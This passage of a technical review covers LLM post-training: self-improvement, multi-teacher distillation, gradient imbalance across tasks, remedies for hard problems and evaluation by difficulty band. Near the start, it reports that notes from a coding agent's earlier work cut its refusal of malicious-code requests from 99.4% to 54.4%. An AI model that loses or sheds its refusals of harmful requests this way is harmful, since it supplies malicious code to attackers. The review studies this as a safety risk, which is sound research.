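A likely cause is that the model gets no practice at refusing, since solving a coding exercise never requires it. The safety scores alone can't confirm this, because a model that gets better at completing all kinds of requests will also complete more harmful ones, even if its tendency to refuse hasn't weakened. Adding refusal examples to the self-training data, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable problems, would test this more directly.

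In the study, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. After it received notes distilled from its earlier programming work, it refused only 54.4%, even though its parameters hadn't changed. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers didn't report a control with equally long but unrelated notes, so the longer prompt may have contributed to the change.

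### Unequal updates in mixed training

Developers often mix several skills in one training run so that none is neglected. Wu, Samanta and colleagues found that equal numbers of problems don't guarantee each task equal influence (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling every task equally often, and measured the length of each task's gradient.

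In a mix of programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, which makes the gradient up to about 3.9 times as long. In a mix of three mathematics sets, the squared length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the harder sets, which makes the gradient up to about 5.7 times as long. The arithmetic result is surprising because a model that almost always solves a problem gets few groups with both right and wrong rollouts.

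Large gradients might be justified if they led to large improvements. To check, the researchers measured each task's learning gain as

average reward over the next s steps − average reward over the previous s steps.

Programming had the largest gradients in its mix but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved least of the three mathematics sets in the second half of training. When the researchers sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of six comparisons and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth.

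Rewards, advantages and text lengths didn't explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. Within a single task, larger advantages tended to go with larger gradients, but the same advantage could produce very different gradients on different tasks. The study shows a clear imbalance in update size but gives less evidence that the imbalance does harm. To measure the harm, the researchers would have to equalise the updates and see whether the tasks with small gradients improved.

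### One teacher for each skill

Instead of relying on one mixed run, some developers now train a specialist for each skill and then combine the specialists in one model. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, do this in three stages:

1. Supervised training on a broad collection of examples gives a common starting model.
2. Separate copies of that model become specialists in different domains through reinforcement learning.
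3. Another copy of the starting model, the student, writes answers to problems from all the domains. The matching specialist acts as its teacher and scores every token.

The name stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. If s(v) is the probability the student gives to token v at some point in an answer, and q(v) is the teacher's probability for the same token, the loss at that point is the reverse KL divergence:

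loss = Σ s(v) × log(s(v) / q(v)), summed over all possible tokens v.

Training averages this loss over the tokens in the student's answers. In the main version, the student learns only from the token it wrote, whose advantage is log q − log s. Suppose the student gives "add" a probability of 0.8 and "multiply" 0.2, while the teacher gives each 0.5. "Add" then has an advantage of −0.47 and "multiply" +0.92, so training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

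Unlike GRPO, this method gives the student feedback on every token, even when all its answers are wrong.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with others on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters. The normalised score is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the specialists, averaged over the three domains. The other columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Normalised score |
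|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, domains mixed | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| Supervised training on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Merging specialists' parameters (better of two recipes) | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
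| MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |

A model learned instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, and its mathematics got worse during the last stage.

MOPD had the best overall score, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning was small. It was ahead by 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software engineering lead amounts to only eight of 500 tasks, each attempted once.

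The researchers then applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Specialist | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
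| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

One model nearly matched or slightly outperformed the specialists on every benchmark. This shows that the method works on a large model, but not that it beats the simpler approach of mixed reinforcement learning, for which the paper gives no results at this size.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. When the researchers replaced the 30-billion-parameter mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student became slightly worse at mathematics than it was before training. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the student's mathematics score fell below 1%. The larger model's probabilities were much further from the student's from the start.

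Other developers have adopted the approach. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers and Kimi K3 from nine.

### A teacher's influence spreads

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that a mathematics teacher's influence extends beyond mathematics even when the teacher is sent only mathematics problems. This can be helpful or harmful.

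They first trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using one teacher at a time. When the teacher came from the same base model as the student, practice on mathematics problems alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming. Practice on programming or science problems improved mathematics in the same way. Students learned much less outside the domain of the training problems when the teacher came from a different base model.

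Students did about equally well whether they trained on easy problems, which the teacher always solved, or hard ones, which it failed in all four attempts. This suggests that they learned the teacher's general way of reasoning more than its solutions to particular problems.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B is good at mathematics but was worse at science than its student. Using it as the teacher on mathematics problems lowered the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

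Li and colleagues then used JustRL-1.5B and Nemotron-1.5B as teachers for one student. Nemotron is weaker at mathematics but much better at science and instruction following. When JustRL taught mathematics, giving it a larger share of the training problems lowered the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following towards JustRL's own. When Nemotron taught mathematics instead, giving it more mathematics problems raised those three scores. The researchers call this the seesaw effect because the student moves towards whichever teacher has the larger share, regardless of the domain that teacher is assigned.

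The effect on mathematics was smaller and less regular. With JustRL as the mathematics teacher, the average score on two benchmarks was 25.1% when JustRL had 2 problems for every 25 of Nemotron's. The average rose to 26.3% with equal shares and 27.1% when JustRL had 25 problems for every 8 of Nemotron's, then fell to 26.4% at 25 for every 2.

In another run, more mathematics practice made a student worse at mathematics. The student learned little from the mathematics teacher, which came from a different base model. The science and instruction-following teacher shared the student's base model and was also very good at mathematics. Giving the mathematics teacher more problems left less training with the teacher that was improving the student's mathematics. Developers therefore need to test each teacher on every skill they care about, including safety. Li and colleagues warn against treating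 the assignment of problems to teachers as a safety boundary.

### Short answers get little weight

Gao and colleagues combined mathematics, programming and instruction-following specialists in the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 and investigated why the results were uneven. They found that instruction following supplied 20.3% of the problems but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and programming. The loss weighted every token equally, so instruction following had very little influence on training.

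The researchers also compared the probabilities that the three teachers assigned to the same tokens in the student's answers, to test whether the teachers contradicted one another. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 for only 0.62% of tokens. Excluding the tokens on which the teachers disagreed most lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Gao and colleagues conclude that disagreement between teachers probably wasn't the main problem. This doesn't rule out conflicting gradients. Even if two teachers agree about every token in an answer, training on a mathematics problem can make a good answer to a different instruction less likely.

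Their method, Open-MOPD, makes three changes. It weights tokens so that each domain starts with an equal share, then shifts weight towards domains where the student is still far from its teacher. It also recalculates the student's probabilities before each update when several updates use the same batch of answers. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following | Average |
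|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Separate specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| Standard multi-teacher distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

The researchers report that the combined model recovered 83.4% of the specialists' improvement with Open-MOPD, up from 35.6% with the standard version. Part of this gain came from Open-MOPD making four updates per batch of answers, while the standard version in the table made one. With four updates, the standard version averaged 29.28%, a recovery of 54%, so the method itself raised recovery from 54% to 83.4%.

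Equal token shares alone raised instruction following from 43.64% to 47.53%, while mathematics fell from 21.26% to 20.55%. This is good evidence that the small share of tokens had limited instruction following. Standard multi-teacher distillation did slightly worse than mixed reinforcement learning here, whereas Ma and colleagues found the reverse with their larger model.

### Recovering general skills after specialisation

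Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, tried to restore general skills that two Qwen3 models had lost through specialisation. The 4-billion-parameter model had been trained for role-play, and the 8-billion-parameter model for medical questions. For each, the original model served as the teacher for general skills, and the specialised model as the teacher for its domain.

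During standard multi-teacher distillation, the gradients for the two goals mostly pointed in conflicting directions. This is almost inevitable because the student starts as an exact copy of the domain teacher, so at first that teacher has nothing to correct. Once the student becomes more like the general teacher, the domain teacher's corrections start to reverse that change.

The researchers' method alternates three updates for general skills with one for the specialised domain. It also concentrates on answers where the student and teacher differ most, and doubles the strength of the general updates. The table gives the average over nine general benchmarks, followed by the average in the specialised domain:

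| Model or method | Role-play | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.39 / 30.92 | 53.36 / 48.13 |
| Specialised model | 30.88 / 41.08 | 41.02 / 54.54 |
| Standard multi-teacher distillation | 43.78 / 42.86 | 42.29 / 54.79 |
| Mixed updates, three general answers per domain answer | 46.10 / 42.00 | 43.19 / 54.55 |
| Alternating updates | 46.51 / 42.60 | 44.63 / 54.59 |
| Full method | 49.07 / 45.00 | 45.84 / 54.71 |

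Alternating the updates added only 0.4 points to the role-play model's general average and 1.4 to the medical model's. Small gains are understandable because several small updates in a row change the parameters almost as much as one combined update, and the conflicting parts still largely cancel. Most of the role-play model's further improvement came from choosing which answers to learn from and strengthening the general updates.

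Even the full method recovered only part of the ability lost through specialisation. The medical model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had fallen from 84.66% to 48.98%, and the method raised it to 59.89%.

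## Which changes to training spread the gains more evenly, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to help models with hard problems by changing how the models sample answers, which answers they train on, what help they get and what they are rewarded for. Some of these methods work only if the model already solves a problem occasionally. Others can help with problems it never solves, but most of those need worked solutions or a stronger model, so the model no longer learns only from its own outputs. Few of the studies report test scores by difficulty level, so the evidence that gains became more even is often indirect.

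### More attempts at hard problems

The simplest remedy, which Tong and colleagues used in *DART-Math*, is to make more attempts at harder problems. A model needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct answer to a problem with pass rate p, so four correct answers take about 4 attempts when p is 0.9, 40 when it is 0.1 and 400 when it is 0.01.

Ding and colleagues' results show that the returns from extra attempts fall quickly. With eight attempts per problem, Llama3-8B used 240,000 attempts and solved 68.6% of the training problems at least once. Allowing up to 64 extra attempts at each harder problem raised the total to 850,000 attempts and the share solved to 86.4%. Raising the limit to 128 took another 410,000 attempts and added only 2.3 percentage points.

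Guo and colleagues limit the computation by giving the model one extra attempt for each failure. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it gets seven more. This can at most double the expected number of correct answers, so it helps little with a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

### Different approaches instead of more attempts

Extra attempts help less if they all follow the same approach. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had Qwen3-4B plan several approaches to each programming problem before solving it. In one version, the model lists approaches and estimates how probable each one is. In the other, called GROOT, it builds a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and picks several different paths through the tree.

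The model then writes one solution per approach, following a hidden instruction in the prompt to use that approach. The researchers discard solutions that mention the instruction and train the model on the remaining correct ones, each paired with the original problem. Planning adds one call to the model per problem.

They trained only on problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. With four attempts at each of 1,833 such problems, it solved 155 using GROOT and 42 using ordinary sampling. The table shows the trained models' results on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, in per cent:

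| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 ordinary attempts per problem | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 64 ordinary attempts, with more random sampling | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 4 attempts with GROOT | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| 4 attempts with listed approaches | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| The same, but only the wrong solutions | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that wrong solutions that followed varied approaches were better training data than correct solutions from ordinary sampling. Having few correct answers to hard problems may therefore matter less than having few ways to approach them. But the ordinary solutions didn't start from a planned approach, so part of the benefit may come from learning to commit to a plan, whether or not the plans vary.

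Training on the model's own varied solutions also worked better than training on ordinary solutions from a much larger model. When the researchers allowed longer answers, pass@64 was 22.8% after training on listed approaches and 13.4% after training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

Even the best model in the table solved fewer than 2% of these problems on the first attempt. When Gurung and colleagues sorted problems by the benchmarks' own difficulty ratings, they found gains mostly in the medium and hard classes and almost no change in the most difficult ones.

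### Rebalancing the correct answers

A developer can also change how often each problem appears in the training data without changing the sampling. Guo and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. Clipping keeps at most four correct answers per problem. Padding repeats the correct answers to each solved problem until there are as many as the model made attempts at that problem.

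For equal numbers of problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 and eight attempts at each, as in the earlier example, the expected shares of the training data are:

| Method | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Clip at four answers per problem | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| One extra attempt per failure | 83% | 16% | 2% |
| Pad to eight answers per problem | 61% | 35% | 5% |

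Padding changes the balance most and needs no extra sampling, but it makes the training set larger. It only repeats existing answers, so if the model solved a hard problem once, it trains on that answer eight times, even if the answer was a lucky guess.

The researchers' fourth method, guided resampling, cuts a correct answer to a hard problem into steps and has the model continue from several intermediate points. Starting partway through makes success more likely, but the model must have solved the problem at least once already.

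With eight attempts per problem, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 42.79% on the researchers' own test after ordinary self-improvement and 45.80% with guided resampling, a difference of 24 problems out of 797. Padding and extra attempts each solved just one problem fewer than guided resampling. Over that test and two outside benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 attempts | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 attempts |
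|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-improvement | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| Clipping | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
| Padding | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
| One extra attempt per failure | 42.47 | 41.96 | 49.11 | 49.08 |
| Guided resampling | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

Padding and guided resampling beat ordinary self-improvement in all four settings. Each of the other two methods did worse than it in one setting. Guided resampling's 43.94% came from cutting answers into four steps. Using two steps gave 42.31% and eight gave 41.80%, so its lead in that column may be partly luck.

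These are averages over all difficulties, and more balanced data doesn't guarantee more balanced gains. One result suggests that padding helped with hard problems in particular. The padded model scored 18.8 points higher on hard problems with the accompanying images than without them, a larger gap than after ordinary self-improvement.

Easy problems remained useful. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 41.78% on the researchers' own test when they removed every problem it solved on all 16 attempts, and 43.04% when they kept those problems.

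Keeping answers from earlier rounds also helped. InternVL2.5-4B averaged 49.68% after training on eight attempts per problem from each of five rounds, and 48.13% after training on 40 attempts per problem made all at once. Padding the answers from the five rounds raised the average to 51.47%.

### Reusing failed attempts

A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning but then continues to a wrong one. *Better, Faster* searches failed attempts for a step that states the right answer, cuts the reasoning off there and has the model write a final answer up to five times. It then adds the correct results to the training data.

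After one round of training on medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 44.46% with these recovered answers and 41.63% without them. Giving the model the right answer as a hint on questions it had failed gave the same score as training without recovered answers, 41.63%. On GSM8K, recovered answers raised the score from 69.75% to 70.74%.

The method needs little extra computation because the model has already written most of the reasoning. But the medical questions have only four options, and a model that considers each in turn may name the right one without a good reason for choosing it. The method also can't help when no failed attempt mentions the right answer. The recovered answers are the model's own, but its initial training used 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

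The complete method also removes repetitive reasoning, and it seems to protect other skills. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on GSM8K with ordinary rounds of DPO, its accuracy on medical questions fell from 52.63% after the first round to 41.32% after the third. With the complete method, it stayed at about 53.5%. That comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from the recovered answers.

### Hints from worked solutions

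Ding and colleagues give the model help on problems where fewer than half of its attempts are correct. They compared four kinds:

- the correct final answer
- a complete worked solution
- feedback on a failed attempt from Llama3-70B-Instruct, which also sees the worked solution
- the opening steps of a worked solution, with more steps after each failure

Llama3-8B's results show that covering more training problems isn't enough. The last two columns give average accuracy on three data sets used in training and on three others, in per cent:

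| Method | Attempts | Training problems solved | Familiar data sets | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied solutions only | – | – | 37.27 | 38.68 |
| Ordinary self-improvement | 240,000 | 68.6 | 36.87 | 39.09 |
| Up to 128 extra attempts | 1,260,000 | 88.7 | 37.55 | 39.32 |
| Final answer | 310,000 | 98.5 | 38.71 | 40.15 |
| Complete solution | 290,000 | 99.8 | 39.14 | 41.08 |
| Feedback from larger model | 310,000 | 97.3 | 39.34 | 41.12 |
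| Opening steps | 320,000 | 90.2 | 41.64 | 41.33 |

Of the four kinds of hint, showing the model the opening steps of a solution led to the fewest solved training problems but the best test accuracy. One likely reason is that the model still had to do part of the reasoning itself. When it saw a complete solution, it skipped steps more often, so its answers made poorer training examples.

Training with hints used about a quarter as many attempts as the 128-attempt method, but it requires reference answers or worked solutions, and a developer with worked solutions could train on them directly. On MATH, the hardest of the three familiar data sets, Llama3-8B scored 14.96% after training on the supplied solutions and 15.54% after training with opening steps as hints. Ordinary self-improvement had lowered its score to 11.70%, so the hints mostly made up for that loss.

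### Solution openings in reinforcement learning

The method *POPE* uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning. For each of 256 hard problems, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeed at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trained on each problem both with and without its opening. It was rewarded for its own continuations and was never trained to reproduce the human text.

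The table gives results in per cent, first for training without solution openings and then for training with them. The model never sees an opening during the test. HMMT is a mathematics competition that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
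| 256 hard | 13.55 → 15.50 | 32.89 → 42.53 | 49.58 → 53.12 | 31.04 → 37.81 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22 → 14.32 | 23.81 → 38.93 | 57.19 → 58.75 | 37.19 → 38.12 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24 → 13.98 | 25.12 → 36.42 | 61.88 → 62.01 | 37.03 → 40.45 |

Openings largely prevented the easy problems from crowding out the hard ones. With 1,000 easy problems in the training set, pass@1 on the hard problems was 13.98% with openings and 2.24% without. Part of this gain may come from extra practice on the hard problems, since adding a second version of each raises their share of the training set from about 20% to 34%.

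The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so its scores on them may include some memorised answers. The competitions are a better test of general improvement. Openings added only 0.1 points to the gain from the largest mix on AIME, but 3.4 points on HMMT, the harder competition. With 16 attempts per problem, the HMMT score rose from 60.07% to 70.38%.

Training the model to imitate the same human solutions made it worse. Its pass@1 on AIME fell from 48.13% to 33.89%, and it solved only 2.00% of the hard problems on the first attempt. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human solutions and the model's own style of reasoning.

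They also investigated why practice with an opening helps even when the model is later given none. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening, it did better with openings but worse without them. They conclude that going back over the opening helps the model learn to reach similar points by itself.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also change the training objective without needing worked solutions. Qu and colleagues tried three such changes on hard problems, and none helped.

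The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The second was looser clipping, which lets an update raise the probability of a rare token further. Neither made many more hard problems solvable than ordinary training did, and both could make the model's token choices increasingly random.

The third was training for pass@k, and results got worse as k increased. One reason is that this objective gives wrong rollouts credit for appearing in the same set as a correct one. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, and training scores every set of four and gives each rollout the average score of the sets that contain it. The correct rollout scores 1. A wrong rollout scores 3/7, or about 0.43, because that fraction of its sets includes the correct one. The gap between correct and wrong rollouts shrinks from 1, when each is scored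 individually, to 0.57, which weakens learning from a rare success.

Other objectives make rare successes count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* takes the difference between a rollout's reward and the group's average reward, then divides it by that average instead of by the standard deviation. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.125 = 7, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when four are correct. Standard GRPO gives about 2.65 in the first case and 1 in the second.

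Gurung and colleagues used this method on programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. On similarly hard problems from the two other benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 0.2% to 0.8% and pass@64 from 5.2% to 11.4%. They didn't run standard GRPO on the same problems, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra weight.

Reinforcement learning worked better after training on varied approaches, but it didn't always preserve the earlier gains. It raised pass@64 from 15.5% to 18.0% when it started from the GROOT-trained model, but lowered it from 17.5% to 16.0% when it started from the model trained on listed approaches. With a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, reinforcement learning reached similar final results from every starting point, but did so faster after training on varied approaches.

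The choice of problems may explain why reweighting looks more promising here than in the tests by Qu and colleagues. Many of the programming problems had at least an occasional correct answer for training to strengthen, while the mathematics problems had none in 128 attempts.

### When leaving out hard prompts works better

Training more on hard requests doesn't always help. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on general requests instead of problems with a single right answer. A model wrote five responses to each request, a separate reward model scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the best response to the worst. They treated requests with low average scores as hard.

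They compared training on the hardest quarter with training on an equal number of requests drawn from the rest. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general responses, after a correction for response length:

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
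| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

Hard requests improved all three models but helped the first two less than easier requests did. The gap almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest model before training.

Dropping the hardest 30% of requests helped Tulu most, raising its AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.37% with the full set to 36.87%. Dropping a random 30% instead lowered it to 33.53%. Xiao and colleagues chose how much to drop by testing several shares on the same benchmark, so the gain is probably overstated. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the score rose by only 0.6 points.

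Better responses to the hard requests didn't solve the problem. Choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five for the hardest 20% of requests gave a score of 33.64%, and taking the preferred responses from Llama-3-70B gave 34.41%. Using Llama-3-70B's responses for the hardest 40% lowered the score to 26.08%. Moving from easy to hard requests during training didn't help either.

These results are a reason not to assume that harder data is better, but they are weak evidence about hard mathematics problems. A request can get a low score from a reward model because it is difficult, because it is unclear, or because the reward model scores it inaccurately. AlpacaEval 2 measures general quality, so a model could do better on it without improving on hard requests.

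### When the hard cases gain and the easy ones lose

The opposite trade-off appears in *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which trained the image generator Qwen-Image-2512. The generator drew an image for each prompt, and a separate vision-language model checked it for mistakes. The method skipped acceptable images. For the others, that model's comments became a more detailed prompt, and the generator learned to produce from the original prompt what a slowly updated copy of itself would produce from the detailed one.

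The generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, rose from 0.747 to 0.818 in the version that checked each revised prompt before using it. On subsets of 500 prompts for each of three tasks, most of the gains came from prompts that had scored badly before training, while prompts that had scored well lost 1 to 4 points out of 100. Some of this difference would appear without any learning, because a prompt that scored badly due to one unlucky image tends to score better next time.

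Wu and colleagues point out that skipping acceptable images directs training towards failures. SELF also skips solved problems, but adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's answers. Training that includes neither practice on solved problems nor a penalty like this does not directly protect what the model already does well.

Learning only from failures also took a lot of computation. In one run of 150 updates, only 1,202 of 4,188 attempts produced a usable training example. Generating and checking images took 154 of the run's 163 GPU-hours.

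### Which problems each remedy can reach

All the methods for mathematics and programming need a way to check answers. They differ in what else they need before the model can learn from a hard problem:

| Remedy | What the model must already manage | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, clipping, padding or guided resampling | At least one correct answer | None |
| Varied approaches | Usually a correct answer, though wrong ones also helped | None |
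| Reused failures | A failed attempt that reaches the right answer | None for this step |
| Greater weight on rare successes | A correct rollout in the current group | None |
| Hints | A correct answer with the hint | Reference answers, worked solutions or a larger model |
| Solution openings | A correct answer with the opening | Worked solutions |

The changes in the first four rows can help with a problem that has a pass rate of 0.01, though sometimes only after hundreds of attempts. Padding, for example, takes little compute but has no effect until the model has found a correct answer.

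If the pass rate is practically zero, making more attempts or giving successes more weight is very unlikely to help. Trying varied approaches can turn some of these failures into successes, and so can rewarding partly correct work, as in the Manufactoria puzzles. Otherwise, the model needs hints or the opening of a solution. But Qu and colleagues expect that some problems need knowledge the model doesn't have, and the opening of a solution may not supply it.

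## What must an evaluation measure to detect the imbalance?

A model's average score can rise even as the model gets worse at the hardest problems. Suppose a test has 500 problems in three difficulty bands, and training changes the model's pass@1 as follows:

| Band | Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 85% | 95% |
| Medium | 200 | 45% | 60% |
| Hard | 100 | 8% | 4% |
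| All | 500 | 53.6% | 62.8% |

The average rises by 9.2 points even though success on hard problems halves, because that loss takes only 0.8 points off the average. Separate scores for each band reveal the loss but not its cause. The training data may have contained too few hard problems, or practice on other problems may have interfered. An evaluator needs several kinds of measurement because the scores also can't show whether the model lost a skill that the test doesn't cover.

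### Difficulty bands that stay the same

Difficulty bands show which problems improved if each problem stays in the band it had before training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. An evaluator who re-sorted the problems after each pass would therefore have compared different sets of problems.

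Evaluators should report accuracy for each difficulty band instead of a single ratio such as group disparity, which can rise even when every band improves. This takes almost no extra work once the problems have labels. However, a band's accuracy doesn't show when a model learns to solve some problems in the band and loses the ability to solve others.

### Choosing the difficulty labels

Difficulty labels can come from several sources:

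| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human levels | Many benchmarks already include them | Often a poor guide to what a model finds hard |
| Base model's pass rate | Measures how often the loop can find a correct answer | Takes many attempts, and the bands apply to one model |
| Average pass rate of many models | The same labels serve every developer | Depends on which models took the test |
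| Item response theory | Allows for the ability of the models that took the test | Needs many results and assumes a single kind of ability |
| The way the problem was built | Supplies unlimited new problems | Designers may misjudge what is hard |

The base model's pass rate is the best measure of difficulty for studying one training run, and Gurung and colleagues used it to select their hard programming problems. After selecting problems this way, the evaluator should score the base model on fresh attempts to avoid selection effects.

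Comparisons between developers need labels that don't depend on one model. Item response theory can supply them. Its two-parameter version is

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

where θ and β are again the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The added term α is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply success depends on ability. If α is 2, a model one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. If α is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. A question with a low α barely separates strong models from weak ones, perhaps because it is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong, so it is a poor test of progress.

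Kordi and colleagues used the one-parameter version, which fixes α at 1. If every model has answered every question, it ranks the questions in the same order as their average pass rates. It is more useful when different models answered different questions, because a question that only strong models attempted would look too easy if judged by its average pass rate. The labels also seem to work for newer models, since the accuracy of Qwen3 models that had not been used in the ranking fell steadily from the easiest band to the hardest.

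Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, offer ready-made labels for six data sets, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. For competition mathematics, programming and chess puzzles, the labels come from human results. For GSM8K, the science questions in ARC and the commonsense questions in Winogrande, they come from thousands of language models. The researchers tried item response models with one to four parameters, and simple versions worked best. For multiple-choice questions, they added a chance c of guessing correctly:

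probability of a correct answer = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

With four options and c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. For programming and chess, the researchers used Glicko-2, a rating system for players, and treated each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. They also asked 50 people to judge which of two questions was harder. Their judgments matched the model-based labels best on GSM8K. Many participants found the ARC and Winogrande questions hard to rank.

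Designers can also build levels of difficulty into a benchmark. Sun and colleagues, who created the Manufactoria puzzles, also wrote tasks in which a program must predict the path of bouncing balls. They made the tasks harder by changing features such as speed, gravity and the number of objects. With several objects, GPT-5's success rate fell from about 80% on the basic tier to about 10% on the medium tier. Because a generator can produce new problems at every tier, a model can't have memorised the answers.

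### One attempt and many attempts in each band

Reliability (pass@1) and coverage (pass@k at large k) can move in opposite directions even within a single difficulty band. Gurung and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on hard problems from Cobalt, a programming benchmark. After the model was trained on correct answers from four ordinary attempts per problem, its pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, but its pass@64 fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. The changes are small, but they suggest that the model could solve fewer problems and solved those more reliably.

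Pass@1 alone can also be misleading over a long run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that between the fifth and twentieth passes of their run, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model's success rate on its training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% over the same period, so training scores did not show the decline either.

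Pass@256 would miss a severe loss of reliability, because a model with a pass rate of 0.9 on a problem and one with a pass rate of 0.1 are both almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. It also counts lucky guesses as successes.

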